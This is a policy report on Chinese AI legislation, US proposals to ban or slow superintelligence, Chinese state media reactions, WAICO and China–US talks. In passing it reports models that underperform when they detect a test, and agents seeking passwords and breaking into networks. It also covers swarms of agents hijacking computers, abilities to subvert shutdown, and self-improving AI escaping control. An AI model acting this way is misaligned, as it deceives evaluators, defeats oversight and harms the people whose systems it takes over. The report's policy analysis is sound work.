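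Bills on the main list are usually completed. ADVANT Nctm found that 12 of the 16 bills in the State Council's 2025 plan had become law or been otherwise completed by June 2026. The government also adopted a few regulations in 2025 that it had not planned, including one that created a visa for young foreign scientists. The NPC Standing Committee can also take up unlisted laws that carry out Party decisions on national security or on "new quality productive forces", Xi Jinping's term for growth driven by advanced technology. A general AI law could be taken up that way, but nothing published so far suggests that one is close.

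In 2026, officials mostly promised research. In March, the NPC Standing Committee promised "further research" on AI legislation in its work report, according to China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). Three days later, the justice minister, He Rong, said China would accelerate that research, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). Wu repeated the promise in May. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reports.

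Sun's statement confirms that the project is continuing, but foreign readers could easily mistake it for a sign of progress. It uses almost the same words as He's statement five months earlier, and it comes from a diplomat. The justice ministry coordinates the government's legislative work, so it would be a more likely source of the news if the project had moved from research to a draft bill.

The content of the promised law is also unclear. In the preface to its plan, the State Council calls for legislation on important uses of AI and on its "common elements", such as data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property and supply chains. The passage does not mention loss of control or dangerous capabilities, so even a comprehensive law on these subjects could do little about superintelligence.

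### Two drafts by legal scholars

Chinese legal scholars have drafted general AI laws without waiting for the government. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, published a Model AI Law in August 2023 and has revised it since. In March 2024, Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and colleagues at other institutions published a competing draft, the AI Law (Scholars' Draft). Both are detailed enough for legislators to start from, but neither has official status.

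The Model AI Law is built around a negative list of AI products and services that could do serious harm. A company would need a licence to develop or provide anything on the list, which a national AI office would keep up to date. Most other AI would need only a filing. The first version also calls for a yearly social responsibility report from developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built.

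The licence for development is the most important difference from current Chinese rules, which do not cover unreleased models. If the AI office put "models that can carry out AI research without supervision" on the negative list, a company would need permission before building one, even if it never planned to sell it.

A negative list works well for a product with a fixed purpose, such as software that controls a reactor. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the model has many possible uses and its developer may discover a dangerous ability only after training. The office would therefore need an early sign of danger, such as training compute or the results of tests on smaller models, to decide which projects required a licence.

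Zhang and colleagues instead propose stricter supervision of "critical AI" (关键人工智能). The category includes AI used in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and sufficiently large foundation models. Developers of critical AI would have extra duties to assess and manage risk. This is closer to the EU's approach, since a large enough model would be covered regardless of its use. Like training compute, size is an imperfect measure of ability.

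The Scholars' Draft also treats general AI separately and says its developers should keep it aligned with human values. This aim is sensible but would be hard to enforce, because nobody has a reliable test of whether a highly capable model shares human values or only appears to. The Model AI Law would regulate such systems mainly through licences, which give officials a clearer decision because they can refuse a licence without proving what values a system has.

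Delegates to the National People's Congress (NPC) have also asked for an AI law. In *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, a newsletter on China's legislature, Changhao lists an AI law among the proposals that delegates keep submitting. Delegates submitted 268 bills in 2025, and the committees that considered them reported no meaningful progress on AI.

### The Five-Year Plan: regulate when a problem appears

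China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, sets the country's priorities until 2030. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to the economist Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments. Most of the AI provisions concern computing power, data, chips and the spread of AI through the economy.

The plan is more reserved about AGI. Johanna Costigan, another contributor, notes that it encourages "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AI with many uses or AGI in the American sense. The government's 2026 work report does not mention the subject, which suggests to Costigan that officials consider it a longer-term goal.

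The chapter on new industries, in the text printed by Hubei Daily (2026), also calls for experiments with "sandbox" and "trigger-based" regulation (触发式监管). In a sandbox, officials let companies try, within limits, something they could not otherwise do, such as running driverless taxis in one district. Under trigger-based regulation, officials let a technology develop and step in when a concrete risk appears.

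Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in the DigiChina collection that the second method often means delaying a sweeping law until problems are widespread and politically important. She sees the same tolerance in China's treatment of generative AI. The chapter calls for legislation on biomedicine, intelligent driving and the low-altitude economy (drones and air taxis), but not on AI in general.

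The plan does not rule out an AI law. The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the plan asked for better laws, policies and ethical standards for AI. But a government that prefers to wait for a triggering event before legislating has little reason to pass an AI law soon.

### The guidance of 9 October 2026

The Party Central Committee and the State Council addressed AI again on 9 October 2026, in joint Opinions on new quality productive forces. The document contains 19 tasks for the Five-Year Plan period. The tenth deals with AI and is five sentences long in the Chinese text reproduced by IT之家.

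Four of the five sentences are about progress and adoption. They call for full implementation of the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council launched in August 2025. They also call on officials to promote AI phones, connected cars and humanoid robots, support basic research, increase the supply of computing power and data, and set up national bases where industries can try out AI. The last sentence calls for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, so that AI remains "safe, reliable and controllable", as translated in The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). The fifteenth task also calls generally for stronger governance of AI and biotechnology, according to National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026).

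The three systems could work together to deal with a misbehaving AI agent. For example, monitoring software at several companies might record agents trying to obtain passwords they were not given. An official centre would notice that the attempts all involved the same new model and warn other users. If an agent then broke into a hospital's network, an emergency team would disconnect it and tell the developer to suspend the model. The guidance leaves all the details open, including who would run the centre and whether companies would have to send it their data.

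Documents called "Opinions" usually set policy direction and do not bind companies directly. National Law Review's *China Issues Opinions on Promoting the Deep Integration of Technological Innovation* (2026) explains this about a similar text issued on 21 October. The guidance of 9 October still matters because it comes from the top of both the Party and the government. It instructs ministries to build these systems, and the CAC could use it to justify a new rule on monitoring agents.

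In July, Xi asked for laws and regulations as well as monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Le Courrier du Vietnam prints his words next to the October sentence, which repeats the last three but not the laws and regulations. The omission could reflect the subject of the October document, which is mainly about economic growth, and the State Council's May promise of comprehensive legislation still stands. But the two bodies best placed to order a bill had an opportunity to do so and did not.

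Under the guidance, officials who cause major losses through blind investment in fashionable technologies will be held accountable, The Business Times reports. The task on AI contains no equivalent provision for officials or developers who ignore a safety warning.

### The case for waiting

Supporters of small rules can point to China's Road Traffic Safety Law, which assumes that every car has a human driver who holds a licence and collects penalty points. That makes little sense for a driverless taxi. The government put an amendment on its 2025 plan, but it was still pending in June 2026. ADVANT Nctm cites the case as an example of how hard it is to fit new technology into old legal concepts. Meanwhile, according to Zhang, robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities because officials created pilot zones and special rules for them.

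An AI law written in 2023 could have become just as outdated. It would probably have focused on chatbots, and legislators would now be trying to extend it to agents. This is mainly a reason to keep technical details out of the law. Legislators could create a licence, name the regulator and set the penalties, and let the regulator update the list of systems that need the licence, as in the Model AI Law.

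The other argument for waiting is that a general law could hold back industry. Xu Anbiao, a member of the NPC Standing Committee, told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a global problem and had to balance regulation with support. Zhang adds that permissive rules were central to the early growth of China's internet companies. But she warns that regulators who wait and then intervene abruptly can frighten investors, as they did in China's earlier crackdown on technology companies. A clear law could therefore be better for business than long tolerance followed by a sudden campaign.

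The cost of a law to industry would depend mostly on which companies it covered. New duties for every registered generative model would be expensive, but a law covering only the few companies that train frontier models would not apply to most of industry, including the hospitals and factories that the "AI Plus" plan is meant to reach.

Waiting for an accident to trigger regulation is most reasonable when the first accident is small and officials can learn from it. For example, if a faulty delivery robot breaks a shop window, regulators can then require better sensors. Waiting is a poor way to handle the irreversible accident that Zeng Yi fears. The guidance of 9 October could help officials see smaller warning signs earlier, but only if companies reported them, which current rules often do not require.

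### The case for a law, and what it would need

The strongest reason to legislate is that no binding Chinese rule requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. The filing assessment mostly covers chatbot output, and TC260's Framework is voluntary.

A general law is only one way to close this gap. The CAC could quickly add tests for hacking or self-copying to the filing assessment, but these would still not cover unreleased models. The State Council could go further with an administrative regulation, which can create licences and larger fines without an NPC vote. It did this for drones in 2023, with interim rules on unmanned aircraft flights. None of the 24 regulations in its 2026 plan is about AI, although the plan leaves room for urgent projects on national security and new productive forces.

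| Route | Who can adopt it | Could it require a licence for unreleased models? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider filing assessment | CAC, with other ministries | No | Covers only services to the public |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes | Ranks below a law |
| General AI law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Yes | Likely to take years |

An administrative regulation seems the most practical choice if the aim is to control a small number of dangerous models soon. A general law would have more authority and be harder for a later government to weaken quietly. It could also settle who is in charge when the CAC, the industry ministry and the police all have a claim. But a general law has to satisfy every ministry with an interest in AI, and those whose main task is economic growth may want a law that mostly promotes the industry, which the official phrase "healthy development"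 would easily allow.

### What the EU's general law shows

The EU regulates AI through one general law, and the result supports both sides of the Chinese debate. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after the proposal. Because AI changes quickly, a Chinese official could reasonably cite that delay as a reason to keep writing narrow rules.

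Applying the Act has also been difficult. Its rules for high-risk uses depend on technical standards, such as those that tell a company how to show that its recruitment software is accurate enough. The European standards bodies did not finish the standards on time, and the EU has postponed the rules. Companies that prepared early spent money on duties that do not apply yet, and job applicants rejected by such software must wait longer for protection.

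Unlike the EU, China has started writing detailed standards before passing a general AI law. It already has them for chatbot content, and a mandatory standard for agents is due around the end of 2027, so a law that relied on these standards could take effect fairly quickly. For dangerous capabilities, China would face the same problem as the EU, because it has no agreed national test for whether a model could escape human control. If a law required such a test before one existed, the government would have to delay the requirement or let companies choose their own methods.

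The EU did not postpone the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. The Code of Practice came out in July 2025, about two months late but before those duties took effect in August. Regulators could start with a few large developers, without waiting for standards on uses as varied as medical devices and job interviews. California went further in this direction with SB 53, which applies only to frontier developers and took effect about three months after the governor signed it.

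Chinese legislators could regulate frontier models first, through a short law or a State Council regulation, and take more time over a general law on data, copyright and ordinary uses of AI. Neither of the 2026 legislative plans lists a separate measure for frontier models.

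## Proposals to slow or ban superintelligence, and China's response

China's current rules and the scholars' drafts of an AI law do not limit how fast companies can improve their models. Several American proposals from 2026 would set such a limit, and one would ban superintelligence, but none of them is law. The best known, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew angry replies from Chinese state media, which read it as a plan to keep China behind.

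| Proposal | Status | What it would stop | Who would decide | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, systems with "precursor" traits and, for a time, all advanced development | A new cabinet-level agency | The agency monitors models throughout their life |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Growth in capabilities beyond an official limit | The Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies |
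| "Pacing the Frontier" | Employees' open letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not specified | It asks for work on the tools |
| Amodei's September essay | One executive's opinion | Unchecked progress | Companies first, then governments | Outside evaluators inside companies |
| Amodei's November essay | One executive's opinion | Use of a new frontier model to build the next one, for 60 to 90 days | Congress, with an agency able to extend the wait | Outside evaluators inside companies |

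### A ban with a low threshold

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

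The first definition is much wider than the usual one. A system that worked about as well as a competent accountant, lawyer and programmer would match people across a broad range of tasks, yet most researchers would call it AGI at most. The October 2025 statement that Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed concerns systems that outperform everyone at nearly everything. The second definition is closer to what people fear, but testers could not safely check whether a model meets it by letting the model try.

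The bill would also stop companies well before they reached superintelligence. It lists six "precursor" traits and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed any of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Internal use counts as deployment, so the bill would cover unreleased models, which China's filing rules do not.

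A regulator needs early signs of danger, because a ban that took effect only once superintelligence existed would come too late. But current models already show these signs. The bill's sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, concludes that it would outlaw the systems frontier laboratories have now, and the sponsors' own description makes that hard to dispute. The ban on possession could also apply to an American who had downloaded a Chinese open-weight model with strong hacking skills.

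Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Since developers often discover a model's abilities only after training, prosecutors would have to show that an engineer had ignored a known risk. This would give companies good reason either to record all warning signs or to avoid looking for them.

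Advanced AI development would pause until the new agency had written its safety rules. The agency would then monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Destruction is feasible only before copies spread beyond one company's data centre. The summary gives no method for finding a training run that a company hides.

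Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how much support the bill would get when Sanders announced it, although he and the right-wing populist Steve Bannon had already found common ground in opposing data centres. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" directed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans could support. When asked how that would work, he referred to the larger bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it. A narrow bill would therefore still have to distinguish between engineers using AI to write code and AI running the research itself.

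### Limits on speed

The SAFE AI Act, the House discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside companies, would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. They would need a way to measure that growth. For example, they could use the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, and let that length double every six months. If a company's January model could complete tasks that take a person 20 hours, its July model would be allowed to complete 40-hour tasks but not 80-hour ones.

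The company would learn the July figure only after training the model, so the limit would mostly control what it did with the finished system. The company would benefit from a low score, which would give it a reason to understate the model's abilities. The model could also score low because it had learned to perform badly when it detected a test, and TC260's 2026 Framework reports that some models do this. Evaluators working inside the company would be more likely to notice either problem than officials who only read its reports.

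The employees' letter is the mildest of the proposals. Its signatories, 1,224 people at frontier AI companies, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they want the means to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the US government had just restricted several models. Besides restricting the two Anthropic models, officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

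Employees turned to the government because no laboratory thinks it can slow down alone without falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. A rule that binds everyone removes the dilemma, provided that everyone can see who breaks it.

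In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but with no better aims, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

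He also says he did not support the pause that others called for in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone well, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers by studying them for longer. But current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes one or two extra years of this work would greatly reduce the risk.

The essay proposes three steps, and companies would not have to take them strictly in order:

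1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that someone can check whether they keep their promises. Anthropic committed itself to this.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei says that parts of this are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
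3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turns the second step into an outline for legislation. Its most concrete element is a 60-to-90-day wait before a new frontier model may help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic now observes a 14-day wait that exempts safety work, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

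Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and simple arithmetic shows why:

time between generations = waiting period + development time

If a company needs 120 days to develop a model with its predecessor's help, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 210 days, 1.75 times its original length. If AI later cuts development to 30 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle to 120 days, four times its original length. The rule therefore slows development only a little while people do most of the research, but much more as AI takes over. These figures are upper limits, because engineers and older models can keep working during the wait.

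A law would also have to define which models trigger the wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and a company could try to present one large advance as several small ones. Embedded evaluators could help here too, by checking the company's records for which model was writing its research code.

Critics who share Amodei's fears think he asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's November essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". Lifland wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,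 objects that Anthropic's plan to lead by example requires it to race towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. However, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

### The opposition in Washington

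President Trump dismissed the September essay within a day. He said "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium would cost the US its competitive edge and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable for what they make, but also thought it was important to stay ahead of China.

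The administration's alternative is the voluntary, one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to controls and audits but does not limit their pace. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei was one of the six executives who signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the event but did not sign.

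David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam says Amodei talks at length about keeping AI under control but never about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

The charge of regulatory capture fits some of Anthropic's ideas better than others. It fits the October draft bill fairly well, since the bill would limit the government's power to halt a model. It fits a waiting period less well, because the wait would fall first on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and would not affect a start-up that adapts an older model. It fits embedded evaluators better than a waiting period, because a small company would find them harder to afford.

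### No equivalent in the EU

The EU has nothing comparable to the ban or the speed limit. Its AI Act does not prohibit superintelligence or limit how quickly a developer may improve its models. The closest measure is the European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model on the European market, which could delay a sale but might not stop the developer from using the model to build the next one.

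A legislator in Britain, which has left the EU, has proposed banning the development of superintelligent AI on national security grounds, Pinsent Masons reports. The campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans. An EU ban would directly prevent little development, since the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies. It would have more effect if it also barred anyone who violated it from the European market.

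### "Coordinated play": the Chinese response

Amodei's September essay combined the slowdown with measures against China. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted to prevent the theft of model weights and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*.

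Global Times, a nationalist tabloid in the People's Daily group, answered in an editorial on 13 September. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese development first and negotiate afterwards. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) lists the measures the editorial objects to: the ban on chips and machinery, action against distillation, and tighter security around model weights. The last objection is the weakest, because protecting weights from theft also keeps them from criminals, which is in China's interest too.

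China Daily, the state-owned English-language newspaper, followed on 14 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed Amodei, and the newspaper called the three men's position a "coordinated play" to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

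The three rivals' endorsements came within hours, which shows that they agreed, but not that they had planned it together. China Daily was also more open to cooperation than Global Times. In the same editorial, China Daily said that the two countries should work together "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and welcomed their planned dialogue on AI safety.

Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman who complained of fearmongering, added that "confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. In these remarks he criticised the executives' motives and manner but did not deny that AI could escape control.

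Chinese experts supplied more detailed objections in Global Times:

- Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, finds Amodei contradictory for admitting that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while asking for measures to hold China back.
- Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argues that companies gain by making AI sound dangerous. Governments then treat them as strategic infrastructure, which raises their valuations and makes it harder for competitors to enter the industry.
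- Xiao Qian, vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan leads, says Anthropic wants protection from cheap open models made in China.

Liu's point deserves some weight because Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. But a commercial motive does not make a warning false, and the break-in at Hugging Face did happen. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) gives better evidence, noting that the same companies were still adding computing power and preparing new models. Anthropic answered part of this criticism in November by delaying a training run.

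Other Chinese experts argue in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) that Amodei and his American opponents share the goal of containing China. This overlooks a real disagreement about safety, but both sides do want the US to stay ahead of China. Trump wants to keep the lead by going fast, while Amodei wants to widen it so that the US has room to go more slowly.

### Would a slowdown freeze the ranking?

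The core of the Chinese complaint is sound. If the leading American model scores 100 points for ability and the leading Chinese one scores 90, an agreement that lets each side gain 10 points a year would keep the gap at 10 for as long as it lasts. China would give up its chance to overtake the US, and the US would give up nothing comparable. If the US also cut off China's supply of chips, China might not even be able to make the gains the agreement allowed.

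Under a ceiling, by contrast, China could catch up. If both sides had to stop at 120 points, the US would get there first and have to wait. The kind of superintelligence ban that Yao and Zhang support is a ceiling, and so are the red lines that scientists drew in Beijing in 2024. Such limits would treat China more equally than Amodei's speed limit, even though they sound more drastic. Sanders and Casar's bill partly loses this advantage because it would use export controls as one way to prevent superintelligence abroad.

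The argument for Chinese restraint starts from the fact that escaped AI agents that hijacked computers across the internet would hijack Chinese ones too. State media accept this premise, but use it to argue for including China rather than for slowing down. Global Times warned that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control", and *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) describes cooperation as the only way forward because no winner can escape the risks.

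Whether the premise also supports restraint depends on how likely people think a loss of control is. As an invented example, if racing ahead would bring China 10 units of benefit and a loss of control would do 1,000 units of harm, racing is a bad bet when it adds more than one percentage point to the chance of disaster, even if the US keeps racing. Below that threshold, China gains by continuing. Two people can therefore agree that a disaster would harm China and still disagree about what China should do. Zeng Yi, who would rather go slower than risk something irreversible, presumably puts the risk above such a threshold, and Gao Wen, for whom "development is paramount", presumably puts it below.

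China and the US would also each need to be able to verify the other's restraint. A government that slowed its own companies without being able to check whether the other country's companies had slowed too would bear all of the disadvantages and get only part of the benefit.

### Can the United States slow down alone?

The US needs China's cooperation only for a long slowdown. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei estimates the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the lead is nine months, each 90-day wait delays an American generation by the full three months, and Chinese companies keep their pace, the lead disappears after three generations.

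The lead would probably shrink more slowly than that, because American research would continue during each wait and Chinese companies learn something from American models. US officials accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of copying American technology through distillation, which Beijing calls common practice in the industry. Any Chinese laboratories that rely on distillation would have less to learn from if American companies released fewer models.

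Chips are the main reason to think the American lead could last. Chinese developers use domestic chips, foreign chips that Washington allows, smuggled chips, and rented time in data centres abroad. Amodei wants to close off the last two. The existing curbs have only partly failed, although China Daily calls them a failure because Chinese companies build competitive models anyway. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent at best. One of his reasons was that American laboratories could devote far more computing power to research, while Chinese ones used most of theirs to serve customers.

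American policy on chip exports has also been inconsistent. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is powerful but not the newest, to approved Chinese customers. A plan that relies on a growing lead would be vulnerable to such decisions for years.

Whether the US needs an agreement with China therefore depends mainly on how long safety research takes. If a year is enough, as Amodei hopes, the US could perhaps use its lead to do the research without one. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than any lead the US has, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. The chip restrictions help the US keep its lead, but they make an agreement harder to reach because they give Chinese officials a reason to treat every safety proposal as a trap.

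An American slowdown would do some good even if China ignored it. The July break-in involved American agents, and slower, better supervised development in the US would make another less likely. But it would not prevent a Chinese laboratory from building superintelligence.

### What Chinese companies say they are building

A worldwide ban would require some Chinese companies to abandon goals they have announced. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a roadmap to superintelligence at the company's cloud conference in September 2025. He called AGI a certainty and only a starting point, and described three stages:

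1. AI learns from people, by absorbing the knowledge they have written down.
2. AI assists people, by using tools and carrying out tasks. Wu placed the industry here.
3. AI surpasses people, by gathering its own data from the physical world and improving itself.

The third stage conflicts with the American bill, which would forbid a system that can automate AI research. It would also cross the first Beijing red line if the system improved itself without human approval. By then, Alibaba had committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would add to that sum.

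Liu Shaoshan's suspicion of American companies also applies to Wu, who was addressing customers and investors. Promising superintelligence gives people a reason to rent more computers from a cloud company. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di contrasts an American quest for the "singularity" with a practical Chinese preference for profitable applications. This common contrast fits the "AI Plus" plan well, but not the goal stated in Alibaba's roadmap.

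The most specific plan is Tang Jie's two-year effort at Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, to build AI that can improve itself. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who joined from OpenAI, said in January 2026 that models had already begun to learn by themselves, but that the change was gradual. If Yao is right, a rule against recursive self-improvement would have no obvious starting point, and regulators would have to choose how much automation would trigger it.

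In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.AI, under its old name, joined American and European companies in a voluntary commitment not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself in advance. There is no penalty for breaking the commitment, but if Z.AI's research on self-improvement succeeds, the company will have to decide whether to apply it to its most important project.

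## International agreements and the China–US talks

No treaty limits how capable an AI system may become. China has founded an international organisation for AI, and its talks with the United States have produced a plan for a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither restricts what a company may train. An effective limit would require governments to let outsiders check their chips and data centres, and neither country has offered this.

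### China's two plans and a new organisation

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 as a short list of principles. One is that AI should always remain under human control. The Initiative also supports tests matched to a system's level of risk and UN talks on an international institution for AI. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* identifies two other principles, respect for national sovereignty and AI as a global public good, as the groundwork for what followed.

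Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Most of its 13 points concern development, such as computing infrastructure, data, open source and training for poorer countries. The point on safety calls for risk assessment, testing and the sharing of information about threats. The plan is not binding and does not limit what developers may build.

Li also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that day. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and WAICO had 38 founding members by August. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan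 and South Africa, but no member of the EU or the G7 group of rich democracies.

The NPC Standing Committee approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru. It is unclear whether the agreement itself is in force yet.

Some countries are trying to stay on good terms with both China and the US. Anna Sytnik, a Russian adviser on the BRICS group of emerging economies, notes in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intellectual majority", 2026) that Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance. The US government has drafted a warning that countries in both groups could lose their place in Pax Silica. India, which wants to speak for developing countries itself, has stayed out of WAICO.

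### What WAICO can do

WAICO, based in Shanghai, has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Each member has one vote. If the council cannot reach consensus, it decides by a two-thirds majority, so with 38 members China could in theory lose a vote by 26 to 12. Sytnik points out that equal votes do not guarantee equal influence over how decisions are prepared. The agreement creates no permanent body of independent scientists, although WAICO intends to help align technical standards. Members settle disputes by consultation, without binding arbitration.

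WAICO has not published a total budget. It will be funded by yearly contributions, voluntary payments from governments, companies and individuals, and income from joint projects. The agreement does not cap a single donor's share or require a public register of payments. An AI company could therefore fund much of the work on standards that its own products must meet, and the public might not find out.

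None of WAICO's published tasks specifically concerns frontier or superintelligent systems. SESEC lists three priorities for the organization: helping developing countries build AI skills, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body, adds technical standards, compatibility between systems and open source. WAICO aims to promote safe and trustworthy AI, but researchers at CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia, conclude that WAICO treats safety largely as a matter of distributing AI capabilities to countries that lack them.

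A foreign ministry spokesman told reporters on 9 November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to Yicai. This is useful to the members, most of which will never train a frontier model. China has promised 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

The council may create working groups, so it could set one up on loss of control. The group would have no authority over American developers, and the agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. That limit is already causing friction. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing in November, Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics and urged countries to counter the military use of AI.

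### Two years of talks between Beijing and Washington

| Date | Event | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | First intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Both affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi's governments agree on a new dialogue | A forum for talks, but no limits |
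| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | Plan for an incident channel, and a dialogue scheduled for November |
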